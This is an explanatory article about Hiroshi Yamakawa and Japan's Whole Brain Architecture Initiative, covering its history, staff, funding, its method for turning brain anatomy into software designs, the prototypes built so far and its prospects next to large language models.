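# Hiroshi Yamakawa and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

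## Hiroshi Yamakawa and how the Initiative is organised

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) is a Japanese nonprofit that promotes research on human-like artificial intelligence (AI) modelled on the structure of the brain. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, co-founded it in August 2015 and chairs it. Arakawa and Yamakawa (2016), in *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative*, write that its purpose is to support research, and most of its activities fit that purpose. It develops design methods, holds seminars and symposia, and awards a small prize for other people's work.

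### The approach and its terms

The Initiative's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve a wide range of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee. Yamakawa gave this definition in *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. A program that plays only shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, is not AGI, however well it plays. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, adds that a general system would have to combine knowledge from its own experience flexibly enough to handle unfamiliar situations.

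The whole brain architecture (WBA) approach is one proposed route to AGI. Its founders defined it in 2014 and 2015 as creating human-like AGI "by learning from the architecture of the entire brain". The approach involves writing a software module for each part of the brain, usually one that learns from data, and connecting the modules the way the brain connects its parts. For example, the basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that neuroscientists associate with learning from delayed rewards. They would become a module for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward.

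Yamakawa argues for modelling AI on the brain because no single theory covers the whole of intelligence. Without one, engineers have to combine many different mechanisms, and there are far too many possible combinations to search by hand or with the computing power of 2021. The brain already has a fair degree of generality, so he proposes to search only among designs that resemble it. The plan rests on his stated hypothesis that several machine-learning modules with well-defined functions can together do what the brain does. If the brain's functions turned out not to divide up in that way, its anatomy would narrow the search much less.

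In 2017 Yamakawa thought that many of the parts already existed. In his view, image-recognition networks had overtaken the corresponding visual areas of the brain. He supposed, for argument's sake and without any measurement, that a third of the work was done. The Initiative was also one of many AGI projects, and he cites a count of at least 72 at the end of 2020. Some of the others, including DeepMind's, also drew on the brain, though more abstractly. He saw WBAI's distinctive contribution as the brain reference architecture, standard design data that would let programmers who know little neuroscience build brain-like software.

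People easily confuse the approach with whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in fine physical detail. The question came up within months of the founding. BICA 2015's *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2015), a programme page from a conference on brain-inspired systems, lists a four-person panel titled "Is WBA whole brain simulation?" Yamakawa says it is not. In the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), the unabridged version of the interview, he calls the brain a "coarse reference" and says the aim is not to reproduce its structure perfectly.

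In his 2021 paper, Yamakawa accepts that a physical simulation could well reproduce human-like intelligence if scientists fully understood the underlying processes. But they cannot yet observe the activity of a whole brain in enough detail, and even with a complete recording, they would still have to work out what the activity computes. WBA designers therefore work at a middle scale, with groups of similar neurons and the connections between them. They leave out processes inside cells, such as metabolism, because these would complicate the design and use computing power. A finished WBA system would resemble human brains in general rather than copy a particular person's brain.

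Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. In 2017, Yamakawa expected that a machine built like a brain would more easily come to share human values. He gave the example of a childcare AI, which would need to understand a child's feelings.

### Yamakawa's career

Yamakawa first heard about AI as a physics student in the 1980s, when the field was mostly symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules that people write. He told the Future of Life Institute that he could not accept this approach and stayed with physics for his master's degree. Neural networks then became popular again, and in 1989 he switched to them for his doctorate. His thesis was on reinforcement learning. Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning, now a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at about the same time, but Yamakawa did not find out for roughly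 two years.

Yamakawa received a master's degree in 1989 and a doctorate in engineering in 1992, both from the University of Tokyo, according to his undated profile on the forum site GreaterWrong. He joined Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992 and by 1994 was working on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. By his own account, he got no further than a rudimentary model.

Yamakawa's next employer, Dwango, found him through the WBA seminars. Dwango, the internet company behind the Japanese video site Nico Nico Douga, had hosted matches between professional shogi players and computer programs since 2010. Its chairman, Mr Kawakami, saw the professionals losing ground and began to think about opening an AI laboratory. He attended a WBA seminar in 2014, and Dwango then offered Yamakawa a job. The Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory opened that October as a long-term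 investment, without expecting early profits. Yamakawa was its director until March 2019.

During the Dwango years he was also chief editor of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the country's main academic society in the field. In 2017 he was planning a series in its journal in which AI specialists would take a technical look at the "singularity" (runaway technological change driven by AI). He wanted the Japanese debate to be calmer. BCCI's *Dr. Hiroshi Yamakawa*, an undated biography, calls him Dwango's director but the society's former chief editor, so he probably gave up the editorship between 2017 and early 2019.

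His university posts have shifted from medicine to engineering. The University of Tokyo's *脳を参考としてヒトのような汎用人工知能を開発する方法論を標準化* (2021), a press release on the WBA design method, names him as a visiting researcher in the medical school and a project researcher in engineering. KAKEN's *Yamakawa Hiroshi*, his entry in Japan's database of public research grants, gives four posts for 2026:

- principal researcher at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Engineering
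- visiting chief researcher at RIKEN, the national research institute, in its Center for Biosystems Dynamics Research
- cooperative professor at the University of Electro-Communications
- researcher at Tamagawa University's Brain Science Institute

The GreaterWrong profile adds a visiting professorship at Kinki University, which is absent from the 2026 list and may have lapsed.

He still leads WBAI, and signed a call for prize nominations as its representative in April 2026. According to his profile, he is also a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese association for alignment research. Yamakawa (2026) announced in *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* that ALIGN had opened the chapter on 1 January 2026 with him as chair. The chapter grew out of a manifesto on coexistence with AI that he published in June 2025.

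### From seminar to nonprofit

The Initiative began as a study group. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Yuuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology started working under the name "Whole Brain Architecture", and they held the first open seminar with Yamakawa on 19 December 2013. Yamakawa later recalled that few companies took AGI seriously then. But interest grew quickly, and by 2017 the group had more than 4,300 participants on Facebook.

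The nonprofit started in August 2015, about ten months after the Dwango laboratory. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that WBAI would promote research on the architecture as a whole, while Dwango's laboratory would support WBAI and develop technology itself. By November the Initiative was sponsoring the BICA conference and had its own one-hour session there. Yamakawa introduced the approach, and his colleague Koichi Takahashi described open software platforms for it.

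WBAI's vision is "a world in which AI exists in harmony with humanity". Its mission is to promote the open development of whole brain architecture, so that human-friendly AGI becomes a public good for humanity. Its values are Study (deepen and spread expertise), Imagine (broaden its views through public dialogue) and Build (create AGI through open collaboration).

Yamakawa favoured openness for a practical and a political reason. Researchers find it hard to pool their efforts when each invents their own architecture, and the brain gives them a common plan that nobody has to argue for from scratch. As neuroscientists map more of the brain, developers anywhere can contribute modules to a shared platform. He thought that having so many contributors would also make it difficult for the result to become "someone's" project. He worried that private use of the architecture would divert it from public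 benefit, which was why he thought a nonprofit was needed.

The political half of this argument is weaker, because a shared plan does not stop a company with more computers and data from building the first working system on its own and keeping it. In the same interview, Yamakawa said the greatest risk he saw was a rise in the number of decision-makers able to wipe out humanity, which he compared to people holding bombs in a very small room. But AGI that anyone can build on could add to that number. He did not resolve this conflict, and said that a good strategy for ensuring complete safety remained elusive.

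### Officers, advisers and researchers

The documents naming WBAI's officers have different dates, and only the evidence for Yamakawa extends to 2026. The 2017 interview names Matsuo as a vice-chairperson and Takahashi as co-representative, but these titles may no longer be current. The sources name only one adviser, Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. An undated WBAI notice, quoted on the bookmarking site Hatena, calls him the Initiative's adviser and reports that a brain-inspired AI project he led had won a place in the programme for Japan's next flagship supercomputer.

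Takahashi and Yamakawa, who were both among WBAI's leaders in 2017, have since joined ALIGN, an organisation devoted to alignment. A slide deck by Hayashi (2025) lists Takahashi as ALIGN's representative in June 2025, with posts at Keio University and RIKEN, and Yamakawa as a member. Takahashi also led a public grant at RIKEN on brain-inspired computing from 2017 to 2021.

Matsuo has become a prominent figure in Japanese AI. According to the University of Tokyo's *Yutaka Matsuo*, he has been a full professor there since 2019 and has chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017. He and Takahashi were among Yamakawa's co-authors on a 2024 roadmap for completing the architecture, so their research ties with him lasted at least until then, whether or not they kept their titles.

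Naoya Arakawa, who wrote the 2016 account of the Initiative with Yamakawa and also co-wrote the roadmap, appears as a researcher, not an officer. For a conference talk in May 2025 (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2025), Arakawa gave WBAI as his only affiliation, while his three co-authors, including Yamakawa, each also listed the University of Tokyo.

### Money and staff

WBAI's total income and the number of people it pays are unclear. Affiliations suggest that much of its research depends on people with jobs elsewhere.

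The only income stream for which there are figures is tiny. In October 2022 Yamakawa and two colleagues, Ayako Fukawa and Yoshimasa Tawatsuji, opened a monthly crowdfunding page on the Japanese site academist, where supporters could pay 330, 1,100 or 3,300 yen a month to read progress reports. They kept it going for some time with little response. When a monthly report ran late, Yamakawa, Fukawa and Tawatsuji (2023), in *BRAロードマップ*, offered readers a draft of the technical roadmap instead. By March 2025 the project had no supporters, and Yamakawa, Fukawa and Tawatsuji (2025), in *2025年2月版WBAI研究開発進捗報告*, gave this as the reason they had not written the February report. The project later gained one supporter at the lowest rate, about two US dollars a month.

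The Initiative has also received help in kind. Panasonic lent its Tokyo showroom for a seminar in 2016, and Dwango's laboratory was supporting the Initiative in 2017, though the form and duration of that support are uncertain.

KAKEN lists two public research grants that involve Yamakawa. Takahashi's grant at RIKEN supported the 2021 paper on the WBA approach. Yamakawa's own grant, held by the University of Tokyo, runs from 2022 to 2026 and pays for a study of behaviour change using the brain reference architecture. Both grants have advanced the Initiative's programme, but neither is income for the nonprofit.

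### Seminars, symposia and the Incentive Award

The seminars that gave rise to WBAI continued after 2015. The fourteenth, on 18 May 2016, was about whether models of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could go beyond deep learning. By then there had been an average of about one seminar every two months, and Yamakawa gave the same frequency in 2017. The seminars were meant to bring together specialists in machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive architecture. Programmers had a separate community on the messaging service Slack and met in person every other week.

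ICONIP 2025, an international conference on neural information processing, included the Third International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop in November. WBAI's plans for 2026 included the eleventh edition of its own symposium, which implies roughly one a year since WBAI was founded.

WBAI also uses the symposium to present its Incentive Award for contributions to brain-inspired AGI. The winner receives a certificate and 50,000 yen (a few hundred US dollars). Individuals, teams and organisations of any age or affiliation can enter and may nominate themselves. For the 2026 round, the judges were to consider papers, datasets and software from the previous five years.

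Yamakawa (2026), in *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, names two recipients for 2025. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University won for work on reverse-engineering natural intelligence with embodied agents and whole-brain data. Meysam Hashemi, of the French medical research institute INSERM and Aix-Marseille University, helped build the first "Virtual Brain Twin" and used statistical inference to fit whole-brain models to the wiring of individual patients' brains. David Rawlinson won in 2024 for exploring biologically grounded neural architectures, and Sūn Yùwěi won in 2023 for algorithms based on global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts selected information to many of its parts. The judges evidently do not require the Initiative's own method, since Hashemi's patient-specific models are closer to brain simulation than to WBA.

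The application form for the 2026 round stopped working during the nomination period, so Yamakawa extended the deadline to 31 May and asked people who had had trouble to try again. He planned to hold the ceremony at the eleventh symposium, in the summer or autumn. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the symposium took place and who won.

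## How the Initiative turns brain anatomy into a software design

Yamakawa proposes searching only among brain-like designs, which requires turning neuroscience into instructions that a programmer can follow. The WBA approach had no clear method for this when it began in 2014. Several years of work revealed three obstacles, which the University of Tokyo described in its press release on Yamakawa's 2021 paper. Few people are expert in both neuroscience and software, and it is hard to train more. There are too many findings about the whole brain for one person to use in a design. Designers also have to choose a suitable level of detail.

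To address the first two obstacles, Yamakawa divided the labour. People who know neuroscience write the brain reference architecture (BRA), and programmers build software from it. Because the BRA has a standard format, many people can work on different parts of it. He calls this approach BRA-driven development.

The BRA has an anatomical half, the brain information flow (BIF), and a functional half, the hypothetical component diagram (HCD). The BIF records which groups of neurons send signals to which others, and the HCD is a hypothesis about what those groups compute. Separating the two is useful because anatomists can often establish that a connection exists, but its purpose is usually a matter of interpretation.

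### Describing the anatomy

A BIF is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a "circuit", and each arrow is a "connection", a bundle of the long fibres (axons) that carry signals between neurons. A circuit can be as large as the entire visual cortex or as small as one group of similar cells, and circuits can overlap. For each circuit, designers record the brain region, the species studied, the number of neurons, the chemical the cells release, whether they excite or inhibit other cells, and the source of the finding. For each connection, they record the sender, the receiver and the approximate number of axons. In the neocortex, they also note whether the connection runs forward, from areas nearer the senses to higher ones, or backward.

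The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) gives two reasons for recording the numbers. Programmers can use them to decide how much data the modules should exchange. The number of axons also suggests an upper limit on the information a connection can carry, which is a clue to what the modules at either end might be doing.

Yamakawa dealt with the third obstacle, the level of detail, by making the uniform circuit the smallest unit that a BIF describes. A uniform circuit is a group of neurons of the same type in one brain region. WBAI assumes that all the neurons in such a group encode the same kind of information, so a programmer can treat their joint output as one variable, in practice a list of numbers. Under this assumption, describing each neuron separately would add detail but no new variables. A connection can end at a circuit of any size,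 but it has to start from a uniform circuit, because the programmer would not know which of a mixed group's signals it carried.

WBAI calls this assumption a hypothesis, and it may be wrong. If neurons of one type in one region carried several kinds of information, the BIF would treat those kinds as one, and the anatomy alone might not reveal the mistake.

A BIF for human-like AI should ideally be based on human brains, but there isn't enough human data. In 2021, neuron counts were available for each region of the mouse brain, with no comprehensive equivalent for humans. Researchers could also estimate what share of a mouse region's outgoing fibres went to each target. Multiplying that share by the region's neuron count gives a rough number of axons running to the target. For example, a region with 100,000 neurons that sent 20% of its output to one target would have an estimated 20,000 axons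 going there.

Designers use mainly human data for the neocortex and data from other primates and rodents for much of the rest of the brain. Yamakawa describes the combined data as "chimeric". The Initiative now calls the composite a "supplemented human connectome with other mammals" and treats it as a hypothesis about human wiring. Combining species is reasonable to the extent that mammals share the deeper brain structures. But if rodents have a connection that humans lack, it could enter the design as a human one.

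### From anatomy to function

An HCD shows software components and the signals that pass between them. Each component corresponds to a circuit in the BIF, and each signal path to a connection. A designer can therefore have two components communicate directly only if there is anatomical support for the link.

Yamakawa's 2021 paper uses the basal ganglia as an example of the matching. One of the circuits is the matrix, which makes up most of the striatum, the basal ganglia's main input area. Another is the substantia nigra pars compacta, a group of dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain.

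| Anatomy (BIF) | Software (HCD) |
| --- | --- |
| Striatum (matrix) | Action-value calculator |
| Substantia nigra pars compacta | Error calculator |
| Dopamine connection to the striatum | Error signal |

The action-value calculator estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. The error calculator works out how far the latest estimate was off, using a standard formula from reinforcement learning, the temporal-difference error:

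error = reward + (discount × next value) − current value

The current value is the reward the program predicted before it acted, and the next value is the reward it predicts from then on. The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the program predicted 0.6 and receives a reward of 1, and the task then ends, the next value is 0. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 1 + (0.9 × 0) − 0.6 = 0.4.

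The error is positive because the outcome was better than expected, so the action-value calculator raises its estimate. If the calculator corrects a tenth of the error each time, the estimate goes from 0.6 to 0.64. With enough repetitions, the estimate approaches 1 and the error shrinks towards 0.

The HCD specifies what each module receives, what it must produce and where the result goes, so a programmer could write both of these modules without knowing what the substantia nigra is.

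### Working out what a region computes

The basal ganglia are a relatively easy case, because the activity of dopamine cells is closely related to reward. Neuroscientists can also interpret cells near the senses and muscles, and "place cells", which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In most of the brain, though, neurons respond to a mixture of things, and recordings do not point to an obvious function. The wiring is better known: mid-scale anatomical data cover almost the entire brain, at least in rodents. Yamakawa therefore proposed a method that starts from the wiring, Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID). It has three steps:

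1. Designers choose a brain region, collect its anatomy in a BIF and decide on its top-level function, the job that the region does as a whole. They also check that some arrangement of components could produce the region's outputs from its inputs. They do all this in parallel, since the choice of region and the choice of function depend on each other.
2. They break the top-level function into smaller functions that fit the circuits and connections, in as many different ways as they can think of.
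3. They reject candidates that contradict findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. The survivors become the region's HCDs.

For the basal ganglia, the top-level function might be to choose actions that bring reward. A candidate in which dopamine signals described the surroundings in detail would probably fail at the third step, because it would not match recordings from dopamine cells.

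Software engineers often break a function into smaller ones, but usually in things that people have designed. Yamakawa accepts that treating the brain like an artefact might not give the desired results, but he argues that its physical mechanisms often serve a purpose because it evolved by natural selection. This is a good reason to expect a brain region to do something useful, but a weaker reason to expect its circuits to have the separable functions that the approach assumes.

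SCID may also leave several HCDs for the same region. Neuroscientists often have competing hypotheses that nobody can yet rule out, so Yamakawa lets designers register HCDs that contradict each other if each passes review. WBAI prefers to have many HCDs left rather than one, and it considers the work unfinished if only one is left because the designers did not think of enough alternatives. The design that looks best for one region may not fit its neighbours, and having other candidates makes designers less likely to run out of options when they join regions together.

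The drawback is that some of the original search problem comes back. If ten regions each had three surviving HCDs, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to combine them. Many would fail because one region's output did not match what the next region needed, and someone would have to identify which ones.

Two published designs suggest that listing the alternatives thoroughly is hard. Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021), in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, tested the feasibility of the method on a region involved in memory and navigation. They produced one plausible HCD and carried out the third step only in part. Where the neuroscience was uncertain, they chose a reasonable engineering model.

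In *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues applied SCID to the six-layered circuit found across the neocortex. They used only documented connections, but selected those that met their chosen algorithm's needs and left out other possible ones. They also warn that the literature under-reports connections to inhibitory neurons. In both designs, the anatomy limited what the designers could propose, but they seem to have relied heavily on existing engineering ideas to choose the design.

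The rules allow some guesswork about the anatomy too. When designers cannot find a suitable uniform circuit, they can define a temporary one, often labeled "makeshift". *BRA Data Preparation Manual* (Yamakawa, 2022) also lets them enter a connection between two small circuits when the evidence only shows a connection between the larger circuits that contain them. The labels make these guesses easy to find, but a design with many of them is based less on known anatomy.

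### Building the software and merging programs

Once there is an HCD, Yamakawa advises against writing a learning module for every component and connecting them all at once. Machine-learning modules often behave somewhat differently than their designers intended, and this gets much harder to control when a system contains several of them.

He recommends starting with stubs, simple stand-ins that follow fixed rules and do not learn. In the basal ganglia example, a programmer might begin with a fixed table of action values and a few lines of code to calculate the error. Once the whole system runs, the programmer replaces the stubs with learning modules, a few at a time, and keeps adjusting the system towards the behaviour described in the HCD. If something goes wrong after a replacement, the programmer has few places to look for the cause.

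This produces a program for one task or a small set of tasks. Yamakawa wants to build a general system by combining different teams' programs. His paper explains the idea with two tasks. In the first, information enters at component A and leaves at component E, and in the second, it enters at B and leaves at F. Two teams working independently would probably divide up the intermediate processing differently, and it would be hard to tell which parts of their programs did the same thing.

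If both teams follow the same BIF, they assign each component to a brain circuit. They may then find that both programs use the same two circuits, which Yamakawa labels C and D, for the intermediate processing. The teams can merge the components assigned to those circuits by keeping whichever version is more faithful to the BRA, or by writing a new one that combines the strengths of both.

Two components that share a circuit may still be hard to merge. Yamakawa notes that the same circuit may perform different functions in different HCDs, since each HCD describes how the brain achieves a particular function. The BIF shows which components the teams should try to reconcile, but they still have to find an algorithm that performs both functions. In 2021 this merging was still a plan.

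### Checking the result

Yamakawa uses two criteria to judge whether a program is brain-like. Adequacy is how well the BRA agrees with neuroscience, and fidelity is how closely the program matches the BRA.

To pass the adequacy check, an entry in the BIF must be new to the database and have direct or indirect scientific support, normally from at least one peer-reviewed article. An HCD's components must also be able to do the region's job together, and their arrangement and behaviour must be consistent with the BIF. Designers do not always need to run a program to show that the components can do the job. Taniguchi and colleagues ran no new simulations for their hippocampal design, relying instead on its similarity to existing methods that robots use to map their surroundings.

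Designers submit their data to BRAES, WBAI's portal for reviewing and publishing BRAs. Software checks the format, and experts then accept the data, accept them if changes are made, or reject them. Most programmers who use a BRA cannot judge the neuroscience themselves, so they depend heavily on this review. The pool of people involved appears to be small. Yoshimasa Tawatsuji and Yamakawa co-authored the neocortex dataset and also manage BRAES, although Yamauchi and colleagues state that neither took part in the editorial decisions about the dataset.

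For fidelity, Yamakawa's paper describes four measures:

- Structural similarity is how well the program's fixed structure matches the BIF.
- Functional similarity is how well a component's behaviour during a task, such as its timing, matches the HCD.
- Activity reproducibility is how well a component reproduces features of the neural activity in the corresponding circuit.
- Performance is how well the whole program does its tasks.

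Structural similarity and performance are the easiest measures to apply to a complete program. The other two are useful for testing single components and for deciding which version to keep in a merger. Performance shows whether the design works, but a program can perform very well without resembling a brain, so the other three measures are needed to show whether it is brain-like.

A program could have high fidelity to its BRA, with the right structure and exactly the behaviour its HCD specifies, even if the HCD was wrong about the brain. Activity reproducibility guards against this best because it uses observations of neural activity. The BRA format can include these observations as data or as a description in words. But Yamakawa wrote in 2021 that tests of behaviour still needed development, so the measures easiest to use on a whole program were also the least useful for detecting a mistaken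 hypothesis.

### Changes since 2021

Later revisions address weaknesses in the original method, including designers' use of "function" in two senses. At a March 2024 meeting at the University of Tokyo, Yamakawa and seven colleagues proposed separating the two senses. A capability is what a circuit can do because of its structure, while a requirement is what the larger system needs from the circuit.

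The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative explains the difference between a capability and a requirement with two groups of neurons that inhibit each other. When one group receives the stronger input, it suppresses the other, so the circuit can switch between two patterns. The circuit has this capability wherever it is in the brain. "Selecting an action" is a requirement, and the circuit can meet it only if its inputs represent the possible actions. Without this distinction, a designer might conclude from mutual inhibition alone that the circuit selects actions, when the wiring only shows that it could. Designers now record both capabilities and requirements in a Function Realization Graph, a hierarchy that runs from the region's top-level function down to the components of the HCD.

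Scale was a more serious problem. *Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* (2024) acknowledges that SCID works only for fairly narrow parts of the brain. It is hard to describe a broad region down to its uniform circuits, and equally hard to break an abstract ability into functions that small. Yet WBAI's guide warns against choosing too narrow a region, because simple wiring fits too many hypotheses. Designers therefore need regions large enough for the anatomy to rule out hypotheses but small enough to describe in full.

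The 2024 paper proposes a "function-oriented" version of SCID to get around this. Designers first define a broad ability and list what it requires. They then divide the ability into independent functions, design components to carry these out, and only then match the components to brain regions. If they cannot find a good match, they divide the ability differently. They can then use ordinary SCID to fill in the details of each region.

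This reverses much of the original order, since the designer's idea of the function now comes before the detailed anatomy. In the paper's example, imagination, many different designs remained possible, and the designer's arbitrary choices are hard to remove, according to the paper. Applying the method to more abilities at once might help, because the same brain regions would then have to satisfy more requirements.

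Building and testing also proved difficult. In *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the approach struggles with large-scale systems. BITS is a framework that guides developers from design through to evaluation. Developers implement each component as a uniform circuit, using either a model that simulates neurons' electrical spikes or a more abstract neural network that needs less computing power. The tests cover task performance, neural activity and structure, much as the 2021 measures did. BITS adds simulated lesions, in which developers damage part of the program to simulate abnormal conditions. Yamakawa had only suggested this in 2021.

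The remaining bottleneck is collecting the anatomical data. For the prototype database, a neuroscience specialist read papers and entered the findings in a spreadsheet. *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024) sets out a plan for collecting such data across the whole brain, with the aim of automating brain-inspired software development. Yuta Ashihara has since worked at Nihon University on extracting the findings from papers automatically and checking them against neuroscience. According to his project report, *脳型 AI の基盤となる神経科学文献からの解剖学的知識の自動抽出* (芦原, 2025), most of the collection was still manual.

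The functional half is now partly automated too. The October 2024 revision of Yamakawa's manual includes columns for a language model's assessment of the design, such as whether a circuit's capability supports the requirement the designer gave it. Designers still write their own explanations, and expert reviewers examine the data before WBAI publishes them.

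## What has been built, and whether brain-like AI would be safer

The design method has so far produced more designs than programs. A few brain-inspired programs have run on robots, but the ones with the widest range of abilities were based on only a rough outline of the brain.

### Early software and the hippocampus

WBAI's first tool was BriCA, which 板谷 (Itaya), 髙橋 (Takahashi) and colleagues (2015) describe in *Brain-inspired Computing Architecture (BriCA)* as software that can connect and run any number of machine-learning components. BriCA only runs these components, which do the learning. The team was still writing the software then, and wanted a community of programmers to use it. By 2021 Yamakawa listed it as one option alongside general-purpose tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. The Initiative also held hackathons in its early years, though it is unclear what the participants built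 or how well it worked.

In 2020 Ayako Fukawa, Yamakawa and two colleagues produced the first HCD using SCID. It covered path integration, the ability to keep track of one's position from one's own movements. For example, an animal that walks three metres east and then four metres north can work out that it is five metres from its starting point without seeing any landmarks. The group hypothesised that a specific circuit in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, does this, but they did not produce a program that performs path integration.

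The 2021 hippocampal model by Taniguchi and colleagues is also a design. It is a probabilistic generative model, which describes how hidden causes, such as an animal's location, produce what the animal observes. Inference goes the other way, from observations to the likely location. Such models cannot contain loops, but brain circuits often do. The designers therefore assigned every anatomical connection to either generation or inference, and let signals that would have closed a loop affect the next moment instead of the current one. The hippocampus in their design combines information centred on the animal with information centred on its surroundings.

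This line of work led to a running program in 2024. It was tested on the "kidnapped robot problem", in which a robot must work out where it is after someone moves it without giving it any information about the move. The program combined a network that learns to predict what the robot will observe with a conventional mapping method. Akira Taniguchi (2025), in *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*, reported that the program located the robot better than conventional models did and solved the kidnapping problem, but gave no numbers.

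This is probably the best example of the approach leading to working software. But the navigation might have improved because the program combined two good engineering methods, not because it resembled the hippocampus. Finding out would require comparing it with a similar program wired differently.

### A model of the whole brain

In *A whole brain probabilistic generative model* (2022), Tadahiro Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues propose using the same kind of mathematics for the entire brain. They offer a framework for developing such a model rather than a finished model. In this framework, the modules learn together by exchanging probabilities.

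For example, one module might handle what a robot sees, x, and another what it hears, y, while both estimate the category of an object, z. The first module computes P(z|x), the probability of each category given the image, and sends it to the second. The second uses this together with the sound to make its own estimate, which it sends back. The first then updates its model of what objects in each category look like, without anyone having to label the objects.

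Several prototypes have worked on real robots. One learned concepts of objects and the words for them by interacting with people. Another learned to use objects from its own experience, and a third learned the names of places. The prototypes were based on a 1999 hypothesis by Kenji Doya, now WBAI's adviser, that the cerebral cortex finds patterns without supervision, the basal ganglia learn from reward and the cerebellum learns from correct examples.

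That is a much coarser guide than a BRA. Tadahiro Taniguchi and his co-authors say that the main prototype did not use the BRA directly, and in November 2025 Akira Taniguchi still listed connecting the two as the next step. The robots are therefore evidence that brain-inspired modules can learn together, but not that WBAI's detailed anatomy improves them.

### Datasets, and language models that help to write them

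Most of the recent output is BRA data. BRAES, the portal for reviewing and publishing it, opened in February 2023, and WBAI later started a series of workshops where people present their datasets. The first, in July 2024, had more than 100 participants, according to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *[Call for Data & Papers] 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024). The third was held at ICONIP 2025, which also offered a tutorial on designing brain-like software.

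Each dataset covers a small part of the brain. Suzuki, Honda and colleagues described part of the hippocampus for the first workshop. Mizuguchi, Tawatsuji and Yamakawa studied the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, and proposed some anatomical structures as new hypotheses. Ko, Tawatsuji and Matsui studied the lateral habenula and its possible connection with depression. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of TM25CILsSpiralingHypothesis*, by Miyamoto, Tawatsuji and Yamakawa, covers how the basal ganglia form habits.

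The neocortex dataset by Yamauchi and colleagues shows how specific these hypotheses can be. They took the wiring from seven publications and assigned a meaning to the output of each main group of excitatory cells. Layer 4 carries evidence from the senses. One group of cells in layer 5 carries what the circuit expected (the prior), and another carries the updated belief (the posterior). The update follows Bayes' rule:

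posterior = (likelihood × prior) ÷ total over all possibilities

Suppose the circuit assigns a probability of 0.7 to a cat and 0.3 to a dog. It then receives a sound that has a probability of 0.2 if the animal is a cat and 0.8 if it is a dog. Multiplying gives 0.14 for the cat and 0.24 for the dog, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.37 and 0.63, so the dog is now more likely. In the design, inhibitory neurons do the multiplying and dividing. An experimenter could show this to be wrong by recording from the two groups in layer 5, so the hypothesis is useful even though it comes without a program.

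In February 2025, Akira Taniguchi and colleagues presented a dataset that joins separate designs for the hippocampus and the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. They hope to use it for a robot whose emotions affect how it navigates. This is a step towards the merging Yamakawa planned in 2021, but they have merged only the data so far, not the programs.

According to KAKEN's *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, Yamakawa's group used language models to help load data from about 250 papers into its anatomical database by the end of fiscal 2023. The group also developed ways to assess the credibility of the data and laid the groundwork for automating the design of HCDs. It rated its progress as better than planned. The grant for this work is 74 million yen (about half a million US dollars), far more than the Initiative's crowdfunding.

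### Progress on the roadmap

Yamakawa's 2021 paper sets four milestones on the way to brain-inspired AGI. There is no documented case of WBAI reaching any of them.

1. A BIF covering almost the whole brain. The 250 papers are a start, but Ashihara and colleagues were still planning the whole-brain collection in 2024.
2. An HCD covering almost the whole brain. Designers have published HCDs for several regions, but these also have to work together, and the hippocampus and amygdala are only two regions.
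3. Integrated software covering almost the whole brain. The robot prototypes connect several modules but did not come from a whole-brain BRA.
4. A continuing search for AGI, in which developers test the integrated software in a virtual environment and update the design as neuroscience advances. This depends on the third milestone.

Yamakawa accepted that something could still be missing even at the fourth milestone, when all the brain's mechanisms seemed to work together. He expected any gap to become clear only at that stage.

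In his 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa gave 2030 as the date for human-level AGI, which was the average estimate of people involved in WBAI. This was a forecast, not a deadline for the Initiative, and it could still turn out to be right. But WBAI is so far from its third milestone that if AGI does arrive by 2030, it will very probably be through a different approach.

### Whether AGI needs the brain as a guide

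The obvious alternative is the large general-purpose model, a single network trained without a separate module designed for each mental ability. In CiNet's *11th CIC Abstracts* (2026), Doya writes that large language models have achieved superhuman knowledge and skills in words and code. He adds that deep learning has shown a network can learn to represent things in context, and to build complex ideas out of simpler ones, just by reducing its errors. But this training takes a huge amount of data and computation, and acting in the physical world is still a challenge.

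This is strong evidence against one step in Yamakawa's argument, that finding the right combination of mechanisms requires the brain as a guide. Language models came to handle a very wide range of tasks without anyone searching for that combination. Some division of labour within them may also develop by itself, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. If so, designers have less reason to specify the modules in advance.

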